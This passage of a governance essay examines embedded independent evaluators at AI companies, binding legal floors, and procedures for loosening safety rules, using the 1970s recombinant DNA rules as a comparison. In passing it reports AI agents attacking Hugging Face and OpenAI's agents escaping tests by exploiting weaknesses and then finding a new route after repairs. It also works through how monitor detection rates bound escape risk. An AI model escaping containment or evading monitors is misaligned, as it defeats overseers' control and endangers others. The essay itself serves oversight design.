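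On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its evidence, because some would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore lets METR see the evidence and publish conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

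Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This is an improvement on the older terms, which still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Those terms let Anthropic block the whole review, although Anthropic did not redact anything.

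Outside review had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reviewer who already believed the conclusion could easily have missed both faults.

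METR had more access for its next assessment, but secrecy was a larger problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

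METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company called it plausible in that version that AI was already speeding up its research by more than a factor of two. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two matched its central estimate but left out most of this uncertainty.

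Others cannot check METR's work in turn. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for a full copy of the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). A confidential copy would address Anthropic's worry about helping rivals, provided the committee can keep it secret.

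OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the main terms:

- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access.
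- Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The last term is the most worrying, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on such a model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the voluntary pilots but argued that they fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

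Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but the objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. A company that grants evaluators access voluntarily can restrict that access later, just as it can loosen its other self-governed rules.

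Money could also weaken the evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them and no standard for what they should see or report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

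From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any US state, according to a July 2026 note by Morrison Foerster. An audit against a company's own framework could reveal that staff are ignoring a rule, but a company that had weakened the rule could still pass. Annual audits may also be too infrequent, because new models appear every few months.

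Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they have it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around precise claims that evaluators would try to disprove. This would help more with claims about monitoring, which evaluators can test directly, than with claims about what goals a future model might have.

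### Limits that companies cannot change

A binding floor is a minimum standard that a company must meet however it revises its own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, set one for recombinant DNA. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, mostly non-scientists. The panel questioned experts on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with some extra precautions. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February 1977. The ordinance applied to private laboratories as well as NIH-funded ones, and in 1981 the city added rules for companies.

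The ordinance did not keep the industry away. Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1982, even though the city limited the size of its cultures, and Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. This counts against the prediction that binding rules would drive research out, but it does not prove that the ordinance helped, because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway. Companies may also have preferred known rules to the possibility of another sudden halt.

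A city's rule applies only within its boundary, but a government with a large market can also regulate companies based elsewhere that sell there. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported. These powers are much stronger than any NIH had. But under the EU code each company still defines what level of risk is acceptable, so how strict the minimum standard is depends on the Commission's willingness to reject lenient definitions.

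Amodei's outline for US legislation, published in November 2026, would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more delay a company will accept when its rivals have to wait too.

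The outline is not law, and it would not bind developers in other countries. Someone would also have to define "much stronger". Anthropic has often reworded its threshold for AI research, so companies would probably argue about that definition more than any other part of the law.

### Designing the procedure for loosening

Even under a strict law, companies would write and revise many of their own rules. Several procedural choices affect how easily they could drop a rule too early.

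**Burden of proof.** When tests are inconclusive, the result depends on which side has to supply the evidence. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of one misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Webull reported that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but chose the higher one because it was uncertain. A procedure could require the same caution by making anyone who wants less protection supply the evidence, while letting staff tighten a rule immediately. The evidence would have to be more than expert opinion, because otherwise the burden would be easy to meet.

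One check is to set standards in advance. In 1976 NIH told scientists how pure a piece of DNA had to be before they could lower containment. By contrast, nobody decided beforehand how many tumour viruses researchers should test after polyoma. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August 2026. OpenAI had written its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold more than a year earlier. An advance standard fails if the company can reword it once a model gets close to the threshold. To prevent this, companies could apply any looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. The US Constitution deals with a similar temptation by delaying changes to congressional pay until after the next election.

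**Trial relaxation.** A company can drop a precaution for a small share of its work and monitor for incidents. If each session has a chance *p* of an incident and monitors catch a share *d* of incidents, the chance of detecting none in *n* sessions is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. If monitors detect none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/(*nd*). A monitor that catches half of all incidents therefore needs twice as many sessions as a perfect one to establish the same bound.

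**Automatic re-tightening.** A relaxation can expire on a set date, or when the company deploys a new model, unless someone presents fresh evidence to support it. The precaution then returns even if nobody has noticed a problem. But renewal can become a habit, as it did with NASA's O-ring waivers.

**Incident reporting that continues after rules loosen.** When NIH stopped registering experiments in 1980, it could no longer see how institutions were applying the rules. California's reporting duties are set by statute, so a company can't remove them by rewriting its framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule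 they choose (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

But California's definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Under the wording that the California State Assembly analysed, it covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A regulator would want to know about a theft before it hurts anyone.

### Would checks freeze bad rules?

The main objection to such checks is that procedures keep people bound by rules that no longer make sense, as happened with the NIH Guidelines between 1976 and 1978.

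But the Guidelines stalled because they lacked a procedure for making changes. Once NIH had one, it revised them about every three months, even with public notice. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold four times in 16 months. If each change had needed 30 days' notice, the notice periods would have taken up about a quarter of that time, and work could have continued under the old wording.

Some rules cause harm while people wait for them to be changed, for example by blocking an urgent security fix. A company could change such a rule at once, on condition that the change lapses after 30 days if the company has not completed the normal procedure. Deciding what counts as loosening is harder, since many revisions tighten one requirement and relax another. A company could assess each part of a revision separately and apply the stricter procedure wherever it is unclear whether a part loosens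 the rules.

The other common objection is that outsiders don't understand the work. Some don't, but in the 1970s the insiders also had gaps in their knowledge. The molecular biologists who drafted the first NIH rules knew little about epidemics, and the committee member who knew about the recent foot-and-mouth outbreak on Plum Island was Sheldon Krimsky, who was not a biologist. The Cambridge residents reached a conclusion close to NIH's.

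AI evaluation takes technical skill, and the people who have it often know or have worked with the staff they are assessing. This makes it hard to find reviewers who are both expert and independent. Mixed teams are probably the best answer, with specialists to run the tests and outsiders to ask why the company wants to relax its rules.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company requires staff to approve every training session in which its AI agents can reach the internet. Over eight months, staff approve 40,000 sessions, with no known incident. Managers ask to end the approvals because they slow the work. The managers expect 2 million sessions in the following year.

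If the requirement is in the company's published framework, California would let the company drop it immediately and explain the change within 30 days. If the requirement is only in an internal manual, the public might never hear of the change. If the company gave 30 days' notice before dropping the requirement, a critic could point out that staff had refused the riskiest requests, so the clean record covers only the safer ones.

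An embedded evaluator then tests the monitoring by staging 50 harmless escapes. The monitor catches 30, or 60 percent. The clean record therefore puts the upper bound on the risk at 3/(40,000 × 0.6), or 1 in 8,000 per session. At that rate, 2 million sessions a year could produce 250 incidents.

The company had promised to end approvals only if it could show a risk below 1 in 100,000. With this monitor, that would take a clean trial of 500,000 sessions, or about three months at the planned pace. Improving the monitor first to catch 95 percent would reduce the trial to about 316,000 sessions, or two months. Either trial could cause dozens of incidents if the risk is near the limit, so the company should run it on a sealed copy of the web. Agents may behave differently there, which is a reason to keep some approvals afterwards.

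The managers' request should wait until they have fixed the monitor and run the trial, and any relaxation should end when the next model arrives. If a law required approval for sessions with a model's safeguards switched off, the request would not cover those sessions.

### Decisions these checks would have changed

If those who wanted less oversight had borne the burden of proof, NIH would probably have kept its central register in November 1980, because no finding about bacteria supported ending it. Standards set in advance might have delayed the K-12 exemption until someone had tested transfer to the gut's most common bacteria. That delay would have slowed research and, judging by the later record, probably prevented no harm.

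If looser thresholds had applied only to future training, the lower threshold for AI research that Anthropic removed in February 2026 would have stayed in place for Claude Opus 4.6 and any model already in training. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the same day because of competition, which neither notice nor evaluators would have prevented. Only a minimum standard that also bound its rivals could have removed the competitive reason for dropping the commitment.

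The clearest case is OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July 2026, after it had repaired the weaknesses its agents had used. The agents began using another route the next day. California's notice rule would not have helped, because OpenAI was not changing its framework. But if the company had been required to have an independent team try to break out of the repaired system before the tests restarted, a competent team would have had a good chance of finding that route first.
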